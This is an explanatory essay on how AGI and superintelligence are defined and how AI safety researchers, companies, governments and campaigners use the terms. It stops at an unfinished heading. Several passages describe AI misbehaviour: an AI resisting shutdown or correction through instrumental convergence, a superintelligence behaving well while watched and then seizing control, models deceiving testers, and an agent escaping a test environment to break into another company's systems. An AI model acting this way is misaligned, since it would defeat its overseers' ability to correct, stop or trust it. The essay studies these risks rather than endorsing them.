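# Artificial General Intelligence and Superintelligence as Shared Concepts in AI Safety

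## What the two terms mean and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all of those tasks. Both terms began among a handful of researchers and futurists and now appear in company charters and government strategies. *AGI*, a 2025 overview by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, cites OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek as companies that intend to build AGI. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI from causing serious harm, often use both terms to state their concerns.

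Those one-line definitions leave open whether "people" means an average adult or the leading specialist in each field, and whether "most tasks" includes physical work such as plumbing. Much of the disagreement arises because different writers wanted the terms for different purposes.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

Superintelligence is the older idea. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think better than people do. The passage is about humiliation as much as danger. Even if people could cut the power at strategic moments, Turing wrote, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

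Fourteen years later, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Good, 1965, quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). The definition covers every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, and compares the machine with the cleverest person. Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good guessed that it would run on "vast artificial neural circuitry", and called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later safety literature is about that condition. Although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is known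 for its warnings about superintelligence, its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation just before the condition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" across almost all fields, from social skills to scientific creativity and general wisdom. Such an intellect could be implemented in anything from a digital computer to cultured brain tissue, and might or might not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and lack the required breadth. In many fields they perform much worse than one person; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

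The essay *agi (disambiguation)* quotes Bostrom's later, slightly looser wording, which describes machines that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version no longer mentions the best human brains, though most people still take the term to mean surpassing them.

### Two coinages of AGI

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in which Gubrud argued that self-replicating molecular factories, or a military production system run entirely by AI, could start an arms race too fast for diplomacy. In the Cold War, people had limited the pace of weapons development because they got tired, made mistakes and resisted being herded into senseless wars. Machines that could replace them would remove that limit.

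Gubrud's definition follows from that worry. AGI means systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to gather general knowledge and reason with it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud's examples are running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. Gubrud expected machines to go beyond the human level. Even a system that merely reproduced human intelligence would outdo people, because it would not tire and its owners could copy it without having to educate each copy for twenty years. But Gubrud thought real systems would develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

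The people who made the term popular had not read Gubrud's earlier definition. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and needed a title. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow AI (a system for one kind of task) is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) dates the suggestion to 2001. Legg co-wrote that paper, which comes from Google DeepMind, the company he went on to co-found. The paper also quotes Gubrud's definition, but without the words "industrial or military".

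Goertzel had two objections to the existing term "strong AI". He thought its opposite, "weak AI", was needlessly insulting to the makers of programs such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "Artificial general intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he admitted that "general" was problematic, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

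Using the name also meant taking a side in an argument within the field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to get back to the original goal of broadly capable machines, after years of work on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" implying that anyone not pursuing AGI was wasting effort. She adds that much of the supposedly narrow work later helped the field advance.

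Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of artificial general intelligence requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was made. It does not mention human performance, whereas most later definitions of the term replace these conditions with a comparison to people.

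### Five definitions side by side

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires autonomy, so a tool that does excellent work only under close direction would not qualify. The definition is not limited to desk work. The later *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI. It also warns against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence.

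In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to all such tests of skill. He argues that with unlimited training data, or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system high skill at any number of tasks and almost no ability to handle a new one. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into new skill. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled over a given range of tasks is the more intelligent. Chollet uses humans as the reference point for general AI, so the range of tasks should be a human one, and the machine should start with roughly the knowledge that people start with.

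*Position: Levels of AGI*, first posted in 2023 by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, returns to defining AGI by performance and divides it into levels. It rates systems on depth (how well they perform) and breadth (how many kinds of task they cover). In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "emerging" system equals or slightly betters an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The framework covers cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Its ratings don't depend on how a system does these tasks, whether anyone has put it to use, or what economic effects it has.

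| Definition | Who is compared with the machine | On which tasks | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 (AGI) | The human brain in general | Any phase of industry or war that needs human intelligence | Performance good enough to replace people |
| Bostrom, 1998 (superintelligence) | The best human brains | Practically every field, social skills included | Performance, by a wide margin |
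| OpenAI, 2018 (AGI) | "Humans", not further specified | Most economically valuable work | Performance with high autonomy; economic value selects the tasks |
| Chollet, 2019 (intelligence) | Humans, as the reference for range and starting knowledge | A stated range of tasks, with credit for coping with novelty | Efficiency of learning |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 (levels of AGI) | Skilled adults, by percentile; unskilled people at the lowest level | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Performance, by any method |

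The second column is vaguer than it looks. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that a company's "humans" could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average over everyone, or even humanity working together. Even within one company, the choice can change. Morris and colleagues measured machines against skilled adults, but three years later Burnell and colleagues proposed a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, a much easier group to beat at, say, contract law. METR sets a harder standard for its own use: expert-level automation of the vast majority of non-physical work, including projects that take months. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) denies that "human-level" can define anything in theory, because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities and no fixed budget of resources, and because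 human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of circumstances. That seems right as a point about formal definitions, but it matters less to an employer or a general, who has particular tasks and people in mind.

The range of tasks has also changed, mostly by losing the physical ones. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and also grease a car. According to Mitchell, in the Scientific American article, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it was clear that machines would go on struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a general weakness, which is that a performance result is only as general as the task set, and whoever claims to have AGI usually picks the tasks.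 The same paper also gives the best reply, which is that if a system produces expert work across a wide span of paid occupations, demanding further proof of generality begins to look like a metaphysical concern rather than a practical one.

### Generality and level are separate

Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do, as distinct from how well it does each one. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person but can do nothing else. Fletcher and Khan make the same point with Google's search engine, which has beaten every individual at recalling facts for at least a decade without anybody calling it AGI. Early chatbots, by contrast, could attempt an essay, a recipe, a short program or a translation, but they did many of these no better than a beginner.

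DeepMind's grid classifies AI systems by how capable and how general they are. In the version that the technology blog Zbigatron reproduces, the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold are superhuman but narrow, the first ChatGPT is general but only "emerging", and artificial superintelligence is both general and superhuman. AGI and superintelligence are thus two regions of one grid, but the grid sets a lower bar for superintelligence than Bostrom does. A system slightly better than everyone at everything would qualify, even though it would not be "much smarter" than the best human brains, as Bostrom's definition requires.

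The grid measures generality more crudely than performance. It has five levels of performance above "no AI" but only two of generality, narrow and general, and it does not specify how many tasks a system must master to count as general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

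### Jagged capabilities

Even a broad system can be better at some tasks than others. Researchers call a system's profile jagged when it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. *agi (disambiguation)* gives the example that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry". People are uneven too, but in familiar ways. Someone who can prove theorems can almost certainly count letters. The same can't be assumed of a machine, so a high score on a hard exam is weaker evidence of general competence for a machine than for a person.

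An average score can hide uneven abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tested models on a battery of human cognitive abilities and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57% of the way to AGI. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the paper's warning still applies: developers can use a system's strengths to work around a deep weakness, which makes the system look more general than it is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging itself and offers a family of scores that vary in how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. If a system scores 90 in nine areas and 0 in the tenth, its ordinary average is 81, but its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, is 0. Neither result is wrong, but only the ordinary average lets the nine strong areas make up for the tenth.

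Jaggedness is also why a system can meet one definition years before another. If machines improved evenly, they would meet all the definitions at nearly the same time, and the wording would hardly matter. Suppose a system outperforms 95% of people in nine of the ten mental faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, such as memory, reasoning and attention, but only 20% of people in the tenth, learning. It might satisfy OpenAI's charter if most paid work requires little learning, or if employers reorganise the work to suit the machine. Under Burnell and colleagues' scheme, it has a significant cognitive weakness because it falls below the median person in one faculty. For Chollet, learning is close to the whole of what intelligence means. These three assessments will differ for as long as the weakness lasts, and nobody can predict how long that will be from the system's performance in the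 other nine faculties.

Something like this has already happened with real systems. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that a kind of AGI may already exist, on the grounds that its model Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. That argument is serious if the definition of AGI gives great weight to software work, but it shows very little under Gubrud's definition, which includes running a mine.

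### Explosion, takeoff and the points in dispute

Two more terms describe what might happen after machines reach the human level. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and each gain speeds up the next. Good coined the phrase, and the idea rests on the observation that designing machines is itself intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. This could last hours or weeks in fast scenarios, or half a century or more in the slow scenario the *Superintelligence FAQ* describes.

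People disagree about whether such a jump would follow, and this is one of their main disagreements. Someone who expects a takeoff of weeks has reason to treat human-level AI as a deadline for safety work, while someone who expects it to take decades can plan to test systems and build institutions along the way, and may not care much exactly when a machine first counts as AGI.

People also disagree about whether the terms refer to any single ability. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Many explain this by the g factor, and Goertzel liked that "AGI" called it to mind. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in the Scientific American article, rejects the idea: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that abilities can conflict, as when the flexibility that makes young children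 fast learners makes them poor long-term planners. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without consulting the psychology literature, even though it contains a working definition.

The remaining dispute is about law and policy. Governments have begun to mention AGI in official strategies, and the definition they adopt could determine which systems a rule covers and who is responsible for them. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that writing one regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". A legislature could still choose one definition and specify a test for it, but developers would then have a reason to build systems that fall just short of meeting it.

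## Who in AI safety uses these terms, and for what

People who work on AI safety fall into roughly five groups. The oldest formed in the early 2000s around Bostrom and around MIRI, which the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The others are safety teams inside AI companies, academic researchers, government institutes, and campaigners who lobby legislators. The groups overlap, and people move between them. Each group uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" for different purposes.

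### What the terms do for each group

Bostrom and Yudkowsky use superintelligence as a premise in an argument about extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the two claims that usually go with it. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not have good goals. Instrumental convergence is that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone, partly so that nobody can switch it off and partly because human bodies are raw material. The machine in this illustration has to be far more capable than its opponents, because a weaker one with the same goal would try the same things and fail.

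MIRI still has a gap of that size in mind. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said on the podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Greenberg, 2026) that superintelligence has no standard definition, and provisionally defined it as AI that is better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. Bourgon thinks that even "Einstein, but for everything" understates it, and prefers to compare an average human with a mouse or an ant, which is a far bigger gap than DeepMind's grid requires.

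Safety teams at AI companies use "AGI" to mean the future product they have to prepare for. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, observes that most safety methods assume one powerful system. These methods include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and monitoring its written reasoning for signs of trouble. If AGI arrives as one system from one developer, that developer can measure its abilities, study its behavior, fix problems and add safeguards before release. The companies' leaders use the terms more dramatically. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

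Many academics have translated the early circle's worries into problems they can study now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, give most of the credit to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They match several of its five problems to older scenarios. The paperclip machine corresponds to "negative side effects", and the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence corresponds to "scalable oversight", which is about how people can check work they cannot easily judge. Researchers can study either problem without having any opinion about AGI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a definition of the field that doesn't depend on AGI, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find this definition appealing, but in tension with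 how safety researchers and organisations talk.

Governments' main joint document, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is about "general-purpose AI" rather than AGI. The term means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition doesn't compare systems with people, so a system can qualify at any level of skill, and ordinary chatbots do. The report treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction, alongside unreliability. Bengio and colleagues say progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI starts to speed up AI research. That last possibility is close to Good's intelligence explosion. They can discuss it without deciding what would count as AGI, which is useful because nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations review the text.

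Campaigners use "superintelligence" to name the kind of AI they want stopped. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which the British group asks parliamentarians to support, praises "specialised AIs" that advance science and medicine and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The treaty proposal and the 2025 public Statement on Superintelligence make the same distinction. It lets a politician oppose one kind of AI without seeming to oppose medical research. But it leaves out the systems that most people use and most safety teams test, which are neither specialised nor superintelligent.

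### How a loose term helps people cooperate, and what it hides

Sociologists have a theory of how groups that mean different things by a word can still work together. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939, when the people involved worked together without having or needing a common theory. Its founder and patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a representative collection of Californian animals. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how the environment shapes evolution. The amateur collectors liked camping trips and adding to their collections, some trappers and farmers wanted money, and the university wanted to serve the people of the state.

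According to Star and Griesemer, the collectors and biologists shared a set of boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but robust enough to stay recognisable from one group to the next. California was one. The collectors' maps of the state showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps showed abstract "life zones", but both had the same outline. Another kind of boundary object is the "ideal type", a description that fits no case exactly and is adaptable because it is fairly vague. Their example is the concept of a species.

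AGI works much like an ideal type. MIRI can treat it as a step towards extinction while a company team treats it as something to test, and the two can still share conferences, staff and research results. The field has gone two decades without an agreed definition, so it helps that people can cooperate without one.

The museum also had strict methods, which Star and Griesemer credit as much as the boundary objects. Grinnell made collectors record each specimen's habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook, so people who knew no evolutionary theory produced data that a theorist could use. AGI has no comparable standard, because several teams have proposed tests but nobody has to use anyone else's. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) recounts that Star later objected to people calling anything with a flexible meaning a boundary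 object. By her stricter standard, AGI qualifies only in part.

It also matters whether people know that they use the terms differently. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), on psychological words in AI governance, distinguishes real boundary objects from "counterfeit" ones. People who share a real boundary object know that others interpret it differently, while people who share a counterfeit one assume that they all mean the same thing. Among specialists, AGI is mostly a real boundary object. Bourgon volunteers that superintelligence has no standard definition, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that rival users of "general intelligence" know the concept is contested and use that to their advantage. Legislators and newspaper readers are much less likely to know that the meanings differ.

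Even specialists can overestimate how much they agree. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists an "Illusion of Consensus" among six traps that it argues are made worse by talk of AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that buzzwords build consensus around expansive and often vague goals. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) attributes the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting values. If so, better evidence about machines cannot settle the definition. A 2023 dispute supports this view. It began when a research team announced that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, both sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

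Still, people in the field can cooperate without using either term. In the field's best-known joint statement, a single sentence from 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without mentioning AGI or superintelligence.

### What researchers have found out about the field

The most detailed account of the field's culture is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed and colleagues. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. These communities include effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future. Ahmed and colleagues examine how the merged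 community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who encounters the idea of superintelligence before starting technical work. The student joins a campus group and reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Funding also helped the community, including grants from the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which dissolved when FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

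*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to raise a concern about monoculture, because a close network that relies on trust and reputation may not challenge its own assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise suggests that researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks by building their own intellectual community outside the universities.

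A qualitative study like this can show how ideas spread, but not how many people hold them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) offers some evidence on how widely they are held. In its 17 interviews with safety experts, many named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. The sample is too small for reliable percentages, but it does show that experts who use the same terms can expect different outcomes.

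*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts more broadly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Earlier surveys had found that answers change with the definition of AGI, so Field used a single definition, from MIRI: AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Many people would call such a system superintelligent, at least in science.

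The answers formed two clusters. In one, people see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. In the other, people see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation. 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, so their concern about catastrophe does not depend on expecting AGI soon.

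The survey is much weaker evidence about safety researchers. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics. But all nine averages Field gives for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers responded. Most of them were also recruited from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

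Field also asked whether people knew AI safety vocabulary. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. People who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but an experiment within the survey offers little support for this. Participants each read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and a vivid warning about the near future had much the same effect as the news article. A few minutes' reading is a mild treatment, so this doesn't refute Field's explanation, but it is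 just as likely that people who are already worried go on to learn the terms.

Roytburg and Miller studied whom safety researchers work with, especially how isolated they are from AI ethics, a neighbouring field focused on present harms such as biased decisions. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 100,000 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped the co-authorships. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs of researchers, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

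The separation is real, but one of the paper's main claims about it is weakly supported. Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between the two fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. In the shuffled network the figure is 86.4%, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide. Also, 51% of authors with at least two papers in the collection had matched keywords from both fields. The study counts only joint papers, and people may read and cite work by researchers they never write with.

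It is less clear why the fields separated. Kasirzadeh suggests that safety researchers began with models of goal-seeking agents, which matter less to the study of bias or privacy, and that many leading safety figures held philosophical views that ethics researchers found irrelevant or objectionable. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) pointed to resources, saying of a conference meant for both fields that "the safety groups have money and presence". Roytburg and Miller say the split has spread to policy, and complain that international safety reports largely neglect bias and fairness. They cite the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but that edition did address bias. The complaint fits the 2026 edition better, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy and copyright.

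### Accounts of risk without a single superhuman system

Some researchers think that AI could be catastrophic, or could reach superhuman ability, without any one machine surpassing people in every domain. The earliest such account is Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services* model (2019). As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many separate services, each limited to its own task, than from one all-purpose agent. One service might design a component, another test it and a third plan its manufacture. Together they could outdo any human organisation. Because this model has no single superhuman agent like the one in the paperclip story, safety work has to deal with how people combine and direct the services.

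Tomašev and colleagues develop the idea into what they call patchwork AGI. In their example, a coordinating agent produces a financial analysis by sending one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to run the calculations, then writing up the results. The group can do something that none of its members can do alone. A network with enough agents of different kinds, and standard ways for them to find and hire one another, might eventually cover the whole range of human tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think economics favours this route, because a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs and firms will choose cheaper specialists that are good enough. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents.

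This account undermines the company team's plan to test AGI before release. Every agent might pass its own safety tests while the network acquires abilities that nobody has examined, and nobody may notice when the network becomes AGI. The change could also be sudden, since a better coordinating program could make existing agents far more capable as a group. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want developers to keep agent markets separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and to watch for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no single member could solve alone. Their proposals still require someone to decide how broad a network's abilities must be before it counts as AGI.

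Kasirzadeh starts from the harms that AI ethics already studies. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event ends or cripples civilisation, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. For instance, manipulation by AI assistants might damage public trust while cyberattacks weaken infrastructure and automation destabilises the economy. Each harm makes the others harder to manage. Because the damage comes from the combination, no single system has to be powerful enough to defeat humanity, and the final shock can be modest. Kasirzadeh says the argument holds with or without AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord would exclude such a case because he defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. This seems an odd reason to ignore it, since the survivors would be no better off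 than after a decisive event.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a third route, in which people lose power without anything having to break down. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending, which depends largely on wages, makes up about 70% of the economy. States also need workers to tax. If AI does the work, wages shrink and so does people's power as consumers, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't. The companies that gain can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the change. Total output might rise throughout, so the usual economic statistics would look good.

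This process needs no sudden jump in ability and no AI that seeks power. It would go ahead even if every system did what its owner wanted, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not enough. But they assume that machines become more competitive than people in almost all of society's functions, including decision-making and companionship, which is nearly the breadth that most definitions of AGI require. Their account therefore needs no single system or dramatic moment, but it still depends on AI becoming general. Kasirzadeh's account does not, so it is more independent of the concept of AGI.

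Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include the feedback that pushes society towards catastrophe but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance or a political backlash. This criticism is fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that economic pressure would undermine political resistance, and that competitors would displace those who hold out. Whether they are right probably depends on how quickly the losses become visible. Jedlička also proposes that the biggest disruption may come before any technological threshold, from conflict among people who expect one. On that view, what politicians and executives believe about superintelligence already matters, whether or not anyone ever builds it.

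### Superintelligence in the British Parliament

By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers were backing ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures also support it. Kamal Ahmed's Fortune article on the campaign, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026), begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which "could be as little as three years away". The next paragraph refers to "such nonhuman 'superintelligence'" as if it were the same thing. A reader would conclude that superintelligence might be three years away, although the forecast was for AGI.

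The coalition's members don't all want the same thing either. In its statement, ControlAI asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, told Ahmed that success would also mean serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel announced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A government could do all three, but someone who supports the statement has not necessarily agreed to the investment or the prohibition. A boundary object is supposed to allow such differences, which helps to explain how the campaign attracted both Conservatives and Greens.

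Differing definitions become a problem when an argument that depends on one is used to support a rule that uses another. Sobel writes that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "nobody will control it once it exists". That is plausible for the machine Bourgon describes, which would be to people what people are to ants. It is much less obvious for a system that narrowly beats human experts at most tasks, which also counts as superintelligent under some definitions. Both articles also cite an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This is good evidence that developers can lose control of the systems they have now, but a rule that applied only to superintelligence would not have covered it.

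A ban on superintelligence would also leave people free to give weaker machines a great deal of authority. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions but is far from superintelligent. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could hand control of society to machines one task at a time, perhaps without anyone building a system that the ban covers.

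## The case for treating superintelligence as a real threshold

People can usually take authority back from a weak machine that misuses it. MIRI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that MIT professor Max Tegmark co-founded, single out superintelligence because they think nobody could take authority back from a system far more capable than people. The three groups often make this case together. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says that people from all three testified in hearings at the Canadian Parliament, and that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026.

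### The argument, step by step

The fullest version is MIRI's *The Problem*. Put together with what the other two groups say, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI can far exceed people at strategy, research and persuasion.
2. With today's methods, such a system would probably have aims that its developers did not intend.
3. If its aims were wrong, nobody could correct it or switch it off.
4. Leading companies are trying to build it.
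5. So governments must stop it before it exists, and they need a name for what they are stopping.

MIRI bases its claim that AI can far exceed people mainly on the limits of brains. Evolution could not enlarge the human brain much further without a wider birth canal, which would have made walking upright harder. A developer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. In the board game Go, programs went from losing every match against professionals to beating the best of them every time in only about a year. Go is a favourable case because a program can practise against itself as fast as its hardware allows and finds out at once who won, which is not possible in diplomacy. Still, the claim requires only that machines eventually pass people by a wide margin, and it would be a strange coincidence if human brains were already close to the limit of what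 is possible.

The claim about unintended aims is based on how developers make AI. They adjust a vast set of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals down, and MIRI thinks this tends to produce rough substitutes for the intended goal. Evolution, by comparison, selected people for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which worked well enough until people invented junk food. MIRI's claim is stronger than the orthogonality thesis, which holds only that a highly intelligent machine could have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a "switcheroo" from saying that bad goals are possible to saying that they are likely. MIRI does argue separately that they are likely, from analogies like the one with evolution and from models that have deceived their testers. This is reasonable evidence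 of a serious risk, but it seems thin support for the more than 90% chance of extinction that MIRI's research leaders give if governments do little.

People might not be able to correct the mistake afterwards, because instrumental convergence would give a capable AI a reason to stop them from changing its goal or turning it off. Testing might not reveal the problem in time. MIRI compares it to judging whether a candidate would abuse high office by how they use power in a board game when they know they are being watched. A superintelligence could behave well until it had a real chance to take over, in which case developers would need to have got its goals right on the first attempt that mattered.

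Few people dispute that companies are trying to build superintelligence. The last step of the argument, that governments should stop it in advance, asks them to act before it exists, which is why supporters want a name for it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defends the terms on practical grounds. Aguirre, FLI's executive director, agrees that there is no single "human level" and that his categories are points on a continuum, but he keeps them because some of those points matter a great deal to society. He thinks the danger lies where high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence overlap. Developers could still build very powerful "tool AI" as long as they avoided that overlap. His "full AGI" already performs nearly every cognitive task at least as well as top experts, and he wants governments to prevent both it and the superintelligence beyond it.

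### Three ways to exceed people

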